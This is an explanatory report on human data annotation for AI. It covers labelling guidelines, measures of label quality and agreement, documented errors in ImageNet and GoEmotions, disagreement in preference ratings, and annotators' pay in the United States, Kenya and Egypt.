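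Raters score the quality of a web page from "Lowest" to "Highest" and, on a second scale, how well a search result meets the needs of the person searching. The two scores can differ widely. An encyclopaedia article about cash machines is very helpful to someone who searches for "history of ATM machines" but useless to someone who searches for "atm near me". Such examples take up much of the manual, including about 14 pages on the lowest-quality web pages.

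Google leaves its raters more freedom than the clothing annotators had. It advises them not to struggle over page quality. If they hesitate between two ratings, they should choose the lower one, and if between three, the middle one. Google also admits the manual doesn't cover every aspect of quality. Raters who truly believe a page is good or bad for some other reason should rate it that way and explain why in a comment.

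Google can tolerate this partly because of how it uses the ratings. Rijo explains that Google combines them across a large sample of searches into a score from 0 to 100, which helps engineers judge whether a change to the search engine was an improvement. One unusually strict rating hardly affects an average over so many searches. But Google also improves its systems by using ratings as examples of helpful and unhelpful results, and a wrong rating does more harm in that use.

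The manual's history also shows that guidelines don't have to keep growing. Over ten years it gained only 22 pages, because Google also cut material. Rijo gives its length as 160 pages in November 2015, when Google first published it in full. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022), it had reached 175 pages by 2020 but fell to 172 in 2021 and 167 in 2022. Google (2023) said that for the November 2023 edition it had simplified the definitions on one of the scales and removed outdated and redundant examples. Most of the recent growth came in January 2025, when new sections on spam and AI-generated content helped take the manual from 170 to 181 pages.

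### Does a longer manual produce better labels?

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) surveyed 298 professional annotators for *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*. The annotators reported poor instructions as the main cause of problems at work, ahead of lapses in concentration and poor-quality images.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 864 people, 156 from four annotation companies and 708 from Mechanical Turk, outlined surgical instruments in pictures from videos of keyhole surgery. Each person received one of three versions of the instructions. The shortest had 168 words and covered only common situations. The second had 446 words and added counterexamples and some unusual situations, such as text covering part of the picture. The third had 961 words and included example pictures with markings and explanations. The four companies and Mechanical Turk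 each labelled the same 234 pictures four times with each version, producing 14,040 annotated pictures.

Rädsch and colleagues compared the outlines with reference outlines using the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 10,000 pixels each that share 9,000 pixels score 18,000 / 20,000, or 0.9. If any instrument in a picture scored 0, for example because the annotator had overlooked it, they counted the picture as a severe error.

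The extra text in the second version made no significant difference. Severe errors went up at some providers and down at others, with a median change of +0.4%. The third version, which added pictures, reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 14% to 52% compared with the second. The odds of a severe error with the third version were 0.37 times those with the shortest version. If an image had a 50% chance of a severe error with the shortest version, the chance would fall to about 27% with the third.

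The example pictures helped annotators recognise what to label, and helped most with difficult images, such as dark ones or those in which instruments crossed. They did not significantly improve the outlines annotators drew once they had found an instrument.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the example pictures from that of the other additions, because the third version also had twice as much text as the second and covered more rare cases. The providers received the three versions in the same order, shortest first, although different annotators worked with each version, at least ten days apart. All the pictures came from a single collection of surgical videos.

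Other evidence suggests that examples are more useful when they show cases readers would otherwise get wrong. Pradhan and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to search the web for pictures that a set of instructions didn't clearly cover. The person in charge of the task decided the correct label for some of the pictures, and software added those labelled examples to the instructions. Across six picture-labelling tasks, the added examples made other workers more accurate, and ambiguous examples helped more than random ones.

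*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) later compared better instructions with the checks that annotation companies usually run, in which experienced staff correct the work before delivering it. The study obtained 57,648 outlines of surgical instruments and examined the companies' work before and after these checks. With the two longer sets of instructions, checking left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Annotators with illustrated instructions and no checks did far better than those with the shortest instructions whose work was checked. Checks helped more with some difficult pictures, such as those with overlapping instruments.

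Rädsch and colleagues used the same three versions of the instructions and the same collection of videos as before, so this isn't an independent confirmation. But it suggests that a buyer with a limited budget should improve the instructions before paying for more checks, at least for tasks like this one.

### When another rule does more harm than good

A new rule can cause more errors than it prevents, because annotators have to remember it while they label everything else. Suppose a dataset has 60,000 pictures of shoes and 100 of flippers. Without a rule that flippers don't count as shoes, annotators label half the flippers as shoes, so the rule can correct at most 50 labels. But if it also leads annotators to stop labelling one ordinary shoe in every 1,000 as a shoe, perhaps a rubber sandal, it adds 60 errors.

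It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The longest instructions in the surgical experiment had 961 words, far shorter than 43 pages, and the extra text in the second version made no significant difference. People can misread rules in the same way as each other. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports systematic misinterpretations in a project that used students and online workers, most of whom had little or no annotation experience. The researchers blamed ambiguous guidelines but did not test a clearer version.

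Using fewer categories can avoid extra rules. If shoes and flippers both count as "footwear", annotators no longer need to tell them apart. The buyer loses that distinction, though, and would have to pay for relabelling to get it back. Annotators would also still need to know whether footwear reflected in a mirror counts.

Another option is to let annotators say they are unsure. On Remotasks they had to answer every question, and Dzieza reports that a wrong guess could get them removed from the task. Google gives its raters a button for releasing a task they can't rate, and lack of expertise is one of the reasons they can choose. It may ask raters who release a lot of tasks for more details. But people mostly skip unusual items, so the finished dataset will contain too few of them unless someone else labels them. Pradhan and colleagues describe a method that deals with this by setting aside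 the items annotators disagree on. If the guidelines settle an item, it becomes a training example for annotators, and if they don't, it shows where the guidelines need work.

Annotators could also ask questions. At DeepMind, the researchers themselves met every week to re-rate some of the data and discuss ambiguous cases, and they consulted outside experts on the hardest ones. In several experiments that Pradhan and colleagues review, annotators could talk to each other or to the person who set the task. In one, discussion led to very accurate labels, but the extra time made it too expensive for many tasks.

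Annotators who have no official channel for guidance set up their own. Dzieza struggled with a task labelling people directing traffic, because the instructions didn't explain whether to include one who was eating lunch on the pavement. Victor, a Kenyan annotator, replied that everyone knew to avoid that task. He used WhatsApp groups to hear about good tasks and held video calls to show others how to do new ones. Such groups can make their members more consistent, but they may settle on an answer that the engineers would reject. An answer from the engineers only helps if every annotator on the project hears it, and adding it to the manual is the surest way to reach them all.

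## What makes a label correct

People call a label correct because it matches a fact, follows the guidelines, or is the one most annotators would choose. For a sharp photo of a dog, "dog" is correct in all three senses. For harder items, a different label may be correct in each sense.

The clothing guidelines on Remotasks required annotators to label a shirt reflected in a mirror, although it isn't a second shirt and most people would leave it unlabelled. When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled 50,000 ImageNet pictures in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), their annotators labelled a television in a barbershop mirror as a television and also tagged it as a reflection, so anyone using the data can decide whether to count it.

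The correct emotion label for a sarcastic post depends on what the author felt. Dzieza cites a Reddit comment, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite", which annotators working for Google had labelled "love". The author was presumably disappointed, so "love" would be wrong even if most annotators missed the sarcasm and chose it. It would be right if the guidelines instead asked which emotion the words express when taken literally.

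Sometimes the facts don't determine which label is correct. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and one chatbot reply says "Sydney" while the other says "Melbourne, I think". Both are false, but an annotator doing preference comparisons still has to pick one. The guidelines may favour the less confident reply. If they don't cover the case, the label records only the annotator's preference.

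What makes a label correct depends on how it will be used. A model that detects tumours needs labels that match the facts, even if most annotators would get them wrong. A reward model has to predict which answers people prefer, so its labels need to reflect the choices people make.

### Quality control

Many projects mix in test items whose answers they already know. Annotators who get too many wrong may lose access to the task or not be paid for it. When the test is short, good annotators can fail by chance. If a project removes anyone who misses three or more of ten test items, an annotator who is right 90% of the time still has a 7% chance of removal. Passing shows only that the annotator agrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

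Researchers use similar checks to clean finished data. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people asked their own questions and compared chatbot answers to them. The researchers discarded 151 of the 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete answer pairs or other odd behaviour.

Another method is to give each item to several annotators and take a majority vote. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a vote of three is right 90% of the time and a vote of five 94%. But a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the annotators share. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier research in which one expert's label was more accurate than the combined labels of ten online workers when the categories were very similar.

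A plain vote also counts careless annotators as much as careful ones. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each annotator is without knowing any of the answers. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the true label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake, such as writing "cat" for a dog.
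3. Recalculate the probability of each possible label, giving more weight to annotators who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose an annotator who is right 95% of the time labels a picture "dog", and two who are right 60% of the time label it "cat". The odds that the first annotator is right are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. The combined odds for the other two are (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1. If cats and dogs were equally likely to begin with, "dog" has a probability of 19 / (19 + 2.25), or 89%, even though most of the annotators chose "cat". The basic method also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If most of them misread sarcasm in the same way, it will treat their reading as correct and give less weight to the one person who understood it.

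Expert review can catch such shared mistakes. One ImageNet picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, which most people couldn't tell apart from a horned viper. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the error by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Vendors can rarely afford that much work on one item, so they usually have experts check only a sample of the labels or the items that annotators disagree on.

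### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can look impressive when one answer is very common, because annotators will often give the same answer by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Amina and Ben each check the same 100 images for dogs. Both say "yes" to 80 images and "no" to 10. Only Amina says "yes" to another five, and only Ben says "yes" to the last five. They agree on 90% of the images, and each says "yes" to 85%. If they had answered at random in those proportions, both would have said "yes" to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the images and "no" to 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each had said "yes" to only half the images, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

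Kappa is unhelpful when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether 200 pairs of test situations were suitable. One accepted all 200 and the other 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Chance agreement was also 99.5%, which made kappa 0. The annotators hadn't done badly, but a single rejected pair gave almost no evidence on whether they would agree about unsuitable pairs.

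Cohen's kappa compares two people at a time. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) recommends Krippendorff's alpha for larger groups, since it also handles missing labels and rating scales. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

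Neither number measures whether the labels are true. Two annotators who make all the same mistakes will have a kappa of 1.

### The Reddit emotion labels

The sarcastic comment about cold food comes from GoEmotions, a Google dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". According to the tutorial *Google Emotions*, 82 raters worked on the dataset, and at least three labelled each comment.

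Surge AI took 1,000 of the comments at random and asked its own annotators whether the original emotion label was reasonably accurate. They found strong errors in 308. If their judgements are right, Google's annotators mislabelled between 28% and 34% of the whole dataset, allowing for a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Surge AI's result may be unreliable, because the company sells labelling and used the result to advertise its service. It did not report how many people judged each comment or how often they agreed. People can also answer differently when asked whether an existing label is reasonable than when asked to label the comment afresh. Still, many of the published examples are hard to defend, such as "hell yeah my brother" labelled as annoyance.

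Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues reported in *GoEmotions* that the labels were of high quality. They used a statistical method that looks for patterns shared by different raters. The labels could still be wrong, because raters who misunderstand the same slang will produce consistent labels.

The Hugging Face page for the *GoEmotions* dataset lists as a limitation that all the annotators were native English speakers from India. Surge AI blames labelling errors in the dataset on the annotators' unfamiliarity with American slang and on their seeing each comment without the discussion around it. One comment said that somebody's "traps" hid the sun. The annotators weren't told that it came from a bodybuilding forum, where "traps" are shoulder muscles. Surge AI did not test the two explanations separately, so it is unclear how much either contributed.

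### Errors in ImageNet

A 2009 check found 99.7% of ImageNet's labels correct, but it covered only part of an early version of the dataset. Later studies looked at the 50,000 pictures that researchers use to test models and found many more labelling errors.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag 5,440 of these pictures whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then examined each one and said whether it showed what the label named, what the model had suggested, both or neither. Their answers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of all 50,000 pictures. The true number could be higher, since nobody checked the unflagged pictures. But the total includes 597 pictures that showed both things, where the original label was incomplete rather than false. Across ten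 test sets of pictures, text and sound, the researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. They also noticed that a correction could be wrong even when all five workers supported it.

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to check every picture instead of relying on flags. The annotators found about 12% of the labels wrong. A third of the pictures showed things from several categories, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 test categories. The original label often depended on which search had turned up the picture. A photo of a desk with a mouse, a keyboard and a phone might be labelled "mouse", which is true but arbitrary.

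At first, the team's annotators labelled every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels across. This made the labels depend on how hard each person looked, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first glance.

Even careful relabelling leaves a lot of disagreement about which labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling project with an earlier one in which people accepted or rejected categories suggested by models. The earlier project implied that 15.7% of the original labels were wrong, and Guo counted 11.1% in the newer one. The two projects agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of the pictures. These figures imply that both rejected the original label for only about 6% of the pictures, and they give a kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, of only about 0.4.

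Wrong labels are especially common among pictures that models seem to get wrong. Guo examined the pictures that all 66 models in a group got wrong and found that 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. A developer who collects a model's failures to find hard cases will therefore also collect many labelling mistakes.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined each of the 676 apparent mistakes their model made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. The model made these mistakes even though the answer key allowed several labels per picture. One picture showed an unbaked bagel, and the model answered "bagel" where the key had "dough".

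Five reviewers separately judged the 221 answers that no earlier panel had considered. They discussed every case on which they weren't unanimous, then voted. Discussion helped because one reviewer sometimes spotted evidence the others had missed. In one case, they identified a yellow car as a taxi by recognising a bridge behind it and looking up what taxis look like in that city.

After also rechecking the older cases, the panel decided that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes were correct or unclear, or that the original label was wrong. That left 378 real mistakes and raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. A person who knew the categories would find about 41% of the remaining mistakes obviously wrong, so bad labels explained much of the apparent error but not all of it. The new accuracy may be slightly too high, because the panel reviewed only answers that differed from the key and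 so could not catch mistakes that the model and the key shared.

### Agreement on judgement and taste

Annotators agree much less when the answer depends on interpretation. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks, two to a talk. They decided whether a sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or assessed a thing. A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences as a reference, and three language models did the same task. The table shows the average Krippendorff's alpha.

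| Who was compared | Evaluation or not | Type of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.19 to 0.23 |
| Students and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Each model with the senior researcher | 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.47 |

One student labelled the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an assessment of a thing, and another labelled it as a judgement of behaviour. The researchers preferred the first label because a period of time doesn't have behaviour to judge, but they accepted that the speaker might also be indirectly judging people. The reference labels were also one person's reading, so a higher score against them doesn't prove that the models understood the sentences better than the students did.

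Raters of chatbot answers also often disagree. Dzieza reports that OpenAI researchers training a model to summarise text agreed only 60% of the time on whether a summary was good. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers two collections of more than 10,000 answer pairs each, with three to five raters per pair. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. Kappa was 0.27 and 0.39 respectively, using a version that counts near misses as partial agreement. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters who chose between chatbot conversations agreed 57.6% of the time on average, and kappa between any two of them ranged from −0.02 to 0.23.

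Experts disagree about labels too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.35 for those on the arts.

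These figures also depend on which answers the raters saw. Lv and colleagues kept pairs of good reports, because a choice between a good report and a terrible one teaches a model little. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) confirms that agreement falls when the compared systems are close in quality. Low agreement can therefore mean that the raters were careless, that they wanted different things, or that the answers were similar in quality.

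### Is disagreement noise or information?

Developers usually treat disagreement as noise. They assume each item has a right answer, take a majority vote and discard the minority's labels. Zhang and colleagues argue this is a mistake for chatbot answers, because most disagreements come from real differences in what people want. They sorted a sample of disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Length was a factor in 38% of disagreements in one collection and 44% in the other. About a fifth involved a request that people could reasonably read in two ways. Errors in the answers were a factor in only 14% and 24%. Sorting the causes also required judgement, and the researchers' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

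If people do want different things, a majority vote loses information. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. If the training data include every rater's choice, the usual reward formula fits best when A scores 0.41 points more than B. After a majority vote, the data are the same as if everyone had preferred A. In tests, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models trained on all the choices still favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were split as when they agreed. They therefore trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which made it better at recognising the pairs that divide people.

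The best evidence that some disagreement is noise comes from asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Differences between people can't explain these changes of mind. Ten people are a small group, but the result suggests that a single split vote is weak evidence of a lasting difference in taste.

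Both views are probably right about different items. A snake belongs to one species, so if annotators disagree about which, at least one of them is wrong. But people who disagree about whether a joke is funny may all be reporting their reactions accurately. Edwin Chen, Surge's chief executive, told Dzieza that jokes written by five people can't be combined into a majority answer. A new rule can settle other disagreements, such as whether to label reflections.

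If annotators disagree only because some of them make mistakes, a project needs just enough annotators for the majority to be right. When independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, going from one to three raises the accuracy of the majority vote by ten percentage points, while going from seven to nine adds little more than one. Three to five annotators per item are often enough, and difficult items can get extra votes, as they did in the original ImageNet project. A single expert may be more accurate than several annotators.

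If disagreement between annotators is information, the project has to measure how opinion is divided, and that takes many more people. When 60% of the population prefers one answer, a random sample of five people has a margin of error of about 43 percentage points, which makes it almost useless. With 100 people, the margin is about 10 points. The annotators also have to resemble the people who will use the system, since 100 annotators from one country may reveal little about taste in another. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators each judged the same 400 pairs of answers, one by an AI and one by a person. They answered two questions about each pair, which came to 40,000 responses per question. With three annotators per pair, the same number of responses would have covered more than 13,000 pairs.

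## How much annotators earn

Annotators are often paid a piece rate, a fixed amount per finished task, so their hourly pay depends on how fast they work. The Nation's *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a $50 assignment that may take six hours or 16, which works out to $8.33 or $3.13 an hour.

Job adverts usually give an hourly figure, the advertised rate, which covers only the time the vendor pays for. The effective hourly wage also counts the rest:

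effective hourly wage = money received / (paid time + unpaid time)

Suppose a task pays 30 cents and takes two minutes. An annotator who did nothing else would finish 30 an hour and earn $9. If the annotator spends 25 minutes of each hour looking for tasks and reading instructions, the remaining 35 minutes are enough for 17.5 tasks, worth $5.25. If the client then rejects a tenth of those tasks and doesn't pay for them, the annotator earns about $4.73 an hour. The time spent searching and reading reduces hourly earnings by $3.75, and the rejections reduce them by another 53 cents.

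Estimates of annotators' hourly pay depend on which unpaid time counts as work. Refreshing a task list at a desk for an hour clearly counts, but it is less clear whether an hour of cooking dinner while occasionally glancing at the screen does.

### A log of work on Mechanical Turk

Most pay figures rely on what annotators remember. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) instead used logs from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser extension. For 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017, the extension recorded when the worker accepted the task, when they submitted it or gave up, and how much it paid.

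The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, or about $2 by methods that account for workers having several tasks open at once. Only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Yet the average client paid $11.58 an hour for finished tasks. This average gives every client equal weight, even though thousands had only one task in the log and one had 405,709. A fairly small number of clients posted most of the badly paid work.

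Most of the unpaid time went on tasks that workers abandoned. These took 45,778 of the 143,981 hours in the log, or almost a third. The extension couldn't record why people gave up, but confusing instructions and broken web pages are likely reasons. Clients rejected 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome was known, so rejection mattered much less than in the example above. Workers may have abandoned some tasks to avoid a rejection, since many clients accept only people with a high approval rate.

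Gaps between tasks added up to only about 4,600 hours, but Hara and colleagues counted a gap as work only if it was shorter than a minute, so long searches for tasks were left out. The time lost on abandoned tasks, however, may be overstated. Half of them lasted less than 30 seconds but the average was over six minutes, which suggests that some people left a task open and walked away. The workers' total earnings divided by their total hours come to about $2.60 an hour without the abandoned tasks and about $1.80 with them.

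Half the workers had logged about six hours or less, so the sample includes many people who had barely started. These newcomers don't explain the low median, because the $1.80 figure, which gives more weight to people who worked long hours, is almost the same. Self-selection is a bigger problem. Workers chose to install the extension, which was meant to help them find better-paid tasks, and experienced workers who already knew where to find good tasks may not have bothered. The log also doesn't show where people lived, so the American minimum wage may be the wrong comparison for some of them.

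The log covers surveys and other work besides annotation. Pay varied widely by task, with a median of $1.13 an hour for transcribing text from images and $10.30 for evaluating videos.

### Kenyan pay up to 2023

Kenyan wages drew wide attention in 2023, when Time reported on the workers at Sama who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Their take-home pay was as low as $1.32 an hour, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Joe, the annotator who labelled driving footage, told Dzieza he earned $1.20 an hour at CloudFactory, and about $10 for a few seconds of video that took him eight hours.

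Annotators recalled averaging $5 to $10 an hour when Remotasks arrived in Kenya, but by early 2023 those whom Dzieza interviewed were making $1 to $3. At 40 hours a week, the earlier rates would have come to roughly $870 to $1,730 a month and the later ones to $170 to $520, but few people had such steady work. Annotators described spending hours on instructions and unpaid training, then doing a dozen tasks before the project ended. If their hourly figures left that time out, they earned less per hour than they reported.

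Remotasks annotators in the United States generally earned $10 to $25 an hour. Anna, an annotator in Texas who talked to the chatbot Sparrow, got about $14 an hour plus bonuses, and preferred it to earning $10 at a local discount shop. Workers for Surge AI reported $15 to $30. Scale advertised $25 an hour for teaching models poetry and $45 for law, and some specialist work paid $50 or more. These figures come from job listings and interviews with a few dozen people, which aren't enough for a reliable average.

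### The United States in 2025

The advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), puts the median wage at $15 an hour, based on 137 answers. Respondents worked a median of 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year.

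Part-time employees, the largest group, earned a median of $14.60 an hour, and full-time employees earned $21. Independent contractors earned a median of $20.50, but only 21 of them gave a usable figure. Contractors have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay, and more of their time is unpaid. 56% of contractors weren't paid for training, compared with 26% of all respondents. Just over half of all respondents weren't paid for the tests they took to qualify for work.

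Waiting was the most common unpaid time. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. For someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, three additional unpaid hours reduce the effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76. Of the 22 people who had worked out their effective wage, 73% believed it had been below the minimum wage for some period. People who already suspect they are underpaid may be more likely to do that calculation.

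Time limits can reduce pay further. A rater at the vendor Telus said that a video might have a five-minute allowance, and that anyone who took ten minutes would still be paid for five. At a rate of $14 an hour, that rater would effectively earn $7 an hour. A former worker on Outlier, one of Scale AI's platforms, described tasks that expired after an hour or two and then paid nothing. In one of them, annotators had two hours to get a model to misbehave and earned nothing if they failed.

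AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited survey respondents through social media and worker networks. Dissatisfied people were probably more likely to answer, and well-paid specialists less likely to hear about the survey. Many respondents worked for the same few vendors, especially Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The $15 median is therefore better evidence about raters at such companies than about American annotators in general, and it may be somewhat too low even for those raters.

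Some people who rate Google's search results earned as little as $10 an hour until 2023, when they won a raise to $14 and a promise of $15 by the end of that year. In 2025, however, a search rater at Telus in Missouri was still earning $14 and said the company paid between $12 and $14.

### Kenya and Egypt since 2024

In their survey of 81 African data workers, Pidoux and colleagues asked about monthly salaries because most respondents had worked for outsourcing firms rather than on piece rates. Of the 56 who gave a figure, 34 earned between $251 and $500 a month and 13 earned less. The survey report states that 72% of those who answered the question earned $500 or less, but the share rises to 81% when the five people in the lowest bracket, under $100, are included.

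Pay of $251 to $500 a month works out to $1.43 to $2.84 an hour for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, which is close to the Remotasks rates of 2023. Of the 62 people who reported their actual hours, 38 usually worked more than eight hours a day, and some of them had contracts for fewer. An unpaid ninth hour each day would lower the range to $1.27 to $2.53 an hour.

The African Content Moderators Union, which has campaigned against these employers, distributed the questionnaire through its own network. Most of the salaries are from past jobs, and nearly all were reported by content moderators in Kenya. The figures are useful evidence about pay at offices such as Sama's, but are of little use for estimating what people earn when they annotate from home or in other African countries.

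The most recent evidence on pay for Kenyan annotators who work at home is anecdotal. In March 2026, 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* described a workforce that often earns "just a few dollars a day". That could mean two hours of work at $1 to $3 an hour, or a full eight-hour day at well under a dollar an hour.

In Egypt, Raymond and colleagues found average platform earnings of $58.76 a month among 680 respondents and calculated an hourly average of $1.22. Nearly half of those who reported the previous month's earnings had made less than $30, while 4% had made more than $300.

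Workers lose some of that money to fees before they can spend it. One respondent's bank contacts no longer dealt with PayPal, so the respondent bought a post office card for 120 Egyptian pounds, about $2.50 or two hours' pay. Another 120 people used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their earnings into Egypt. The averages include people paid to watch videos or like posts, so they don't measure labelling pay alone.

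### Comparing pay with local wages

In dollars, the American median is 12 times the Egyptian average. But a dollar buys much more in Cairo than in Missouri, so local wages are a better guide to what the pay is worth. The comparison wages in the table come from the researchers, except for the Missouri minimum wage, which comes from a worker they interviewed.

| Workers | Pay | Local wage | Pay as a share of local wage |
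|---|---|---|---|
| United States, median | $15 an hour | $7.25, federal minimum | 207% |
| United States, median | $15 an hour | $13.75, Missouri minimum in 2025 | 109% |
| Kenya, most common bracket | $251 to $500 a month | $590, national average | 43% to 85% |
| Egypt, average | $1.22 an hour | $1.01, national average | 121% |
| Egypt, average | $58.76 a month | $147, national minimum | 40% |

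The two Egyptian rows describe the same group of people. Raymond and colleagues stress that their monthly income is less than half the minimum wage. This is mostly because they averaged only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, while the minimum wage is for a full month's work. At $1.22 an hour, they would reach it by working about 28 hours a week, so their hourly pay is ordinary by Egyptian standards. That rate may not help someone who can't get enough work. Respondents complained about an unreliable supply of tasks, and three quarters depended on platform income to pay their bills.

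The Kenyan annotation jobs were mostly full-time, so short hours can't explain why they paid less than the national average. But that average includes senior staff and people in well-paid industries, and a new employee in many occupations would earn less than that. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether annotation paid worse than the other jobs these workers could have had.

A minimum wage may also fall short of a living wage, which is the amount a worker needs for a modest but decent life, including housing, food and healthcare. That amount depends on local prices and family size. A Google DeepMind researcher told Dzieza that the annotators on Sparrow received at least the living wage for their location. In the American survey, a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. A Telus worker in Virginia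 who worked eight hours a day for $14 an hour couldn't cover basic needs, even though the wage was almost double the federal minimum. These accounts suggest that many American annotators earn less than a living wage, but more than half of those surveyed had other jobs or only part-time hours, so low hourly pay may not be the only cause.

### Professional rates in 2026

Advertised rates for professionals are much higher. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compiles rates from the public job boards of AI training platforms. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour both for mathematics and science and for red teaming.

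Rates for similar work differed widely between platforms. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. Part of the gap may reflect different jobs, since the category could include both surgeons and bookkeepers. But gaps were also large in narrower categories. For law alone, counting roles in all countries, medians ranged from $20 an hour at one platform to $141 at another.

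Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, reports that Mercor claimed to pay an average of $86 an hour and a total of about $2 million a day. Its listings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. Mercor has also said it pays 30,000 contractors a total of $4 million a day, or about $133 each per day.

At $86 an hour, $133 pays for a little over an hour and a half of work. If Mercor pays that amount seven days a week, the average contractor works about 11 hours and earns about $930 a week, more than twice the weekly pay of the median worker in the American survey. But Angelo reports that some contractors log ten hours a week and others 40 or more, and that projects last weeks or months. An average contractor would earn the annual equivalent, about $48,500, only if the work never stopped.

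Pay can also fall from one project to the next. In 2025 Mercor suddenly dropped thousands of labellers, then took them back for a similar project at considerably lower pay, according to *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026). That account gives no amounts, so it is evidence that cuts happen but not of their usual size.

### Why advertised rates overstate income

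The median pay across job adverts gives each advert equal weight, however many people it hires. Suppose one advert offers $150 an hour and hires ten specialists, while another offers $20 and hires 990 generalists. The average of the two adverts is $85 an hour, but the average across the workers is $21.30. Job boards can't correct for this because they rarely know how many people each advert hires. Job boards and vendors also benefit from attracting applicants, so they have little reason to emphasise unpaid time.

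The number of adverts is also a poor guide to the amount of work. For Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), the newsroom Africa Uncensored collected more than 5,770 listings that the platform Mindrift posted between March and July 2025, and found only 238 different job titles, an average of 24 listings for each. Some titles differed only slightly and had identical descriptions. Mindrift replied that it posts the same role in many regions because freelancers anywhere can do it.

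Mindrift offers what it calls "gigs" and does not promise any work. It pays for each accurately completed task, so contributors earn nothing when they have no tasks. By July 2025 its chat server had 10,000 members. The company said that contributors typically work only a few hours a week, and that it needs a large pool to supply experts when a client asks for them. A South African member told reporters that she spent much of her day waiting and refreshing the screen.

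Unpaid preparation lowers the effective hourly wage most when a project is short. A biologist might spend eight unpaid hours on tests and training for a job advertised at $90 an hour. If the project then provides 12 hours of work, the biologist earns $1,080 for 20 hours, or $54 an hour. If it ends after two hours of work, the effective wage is $18 an hour.

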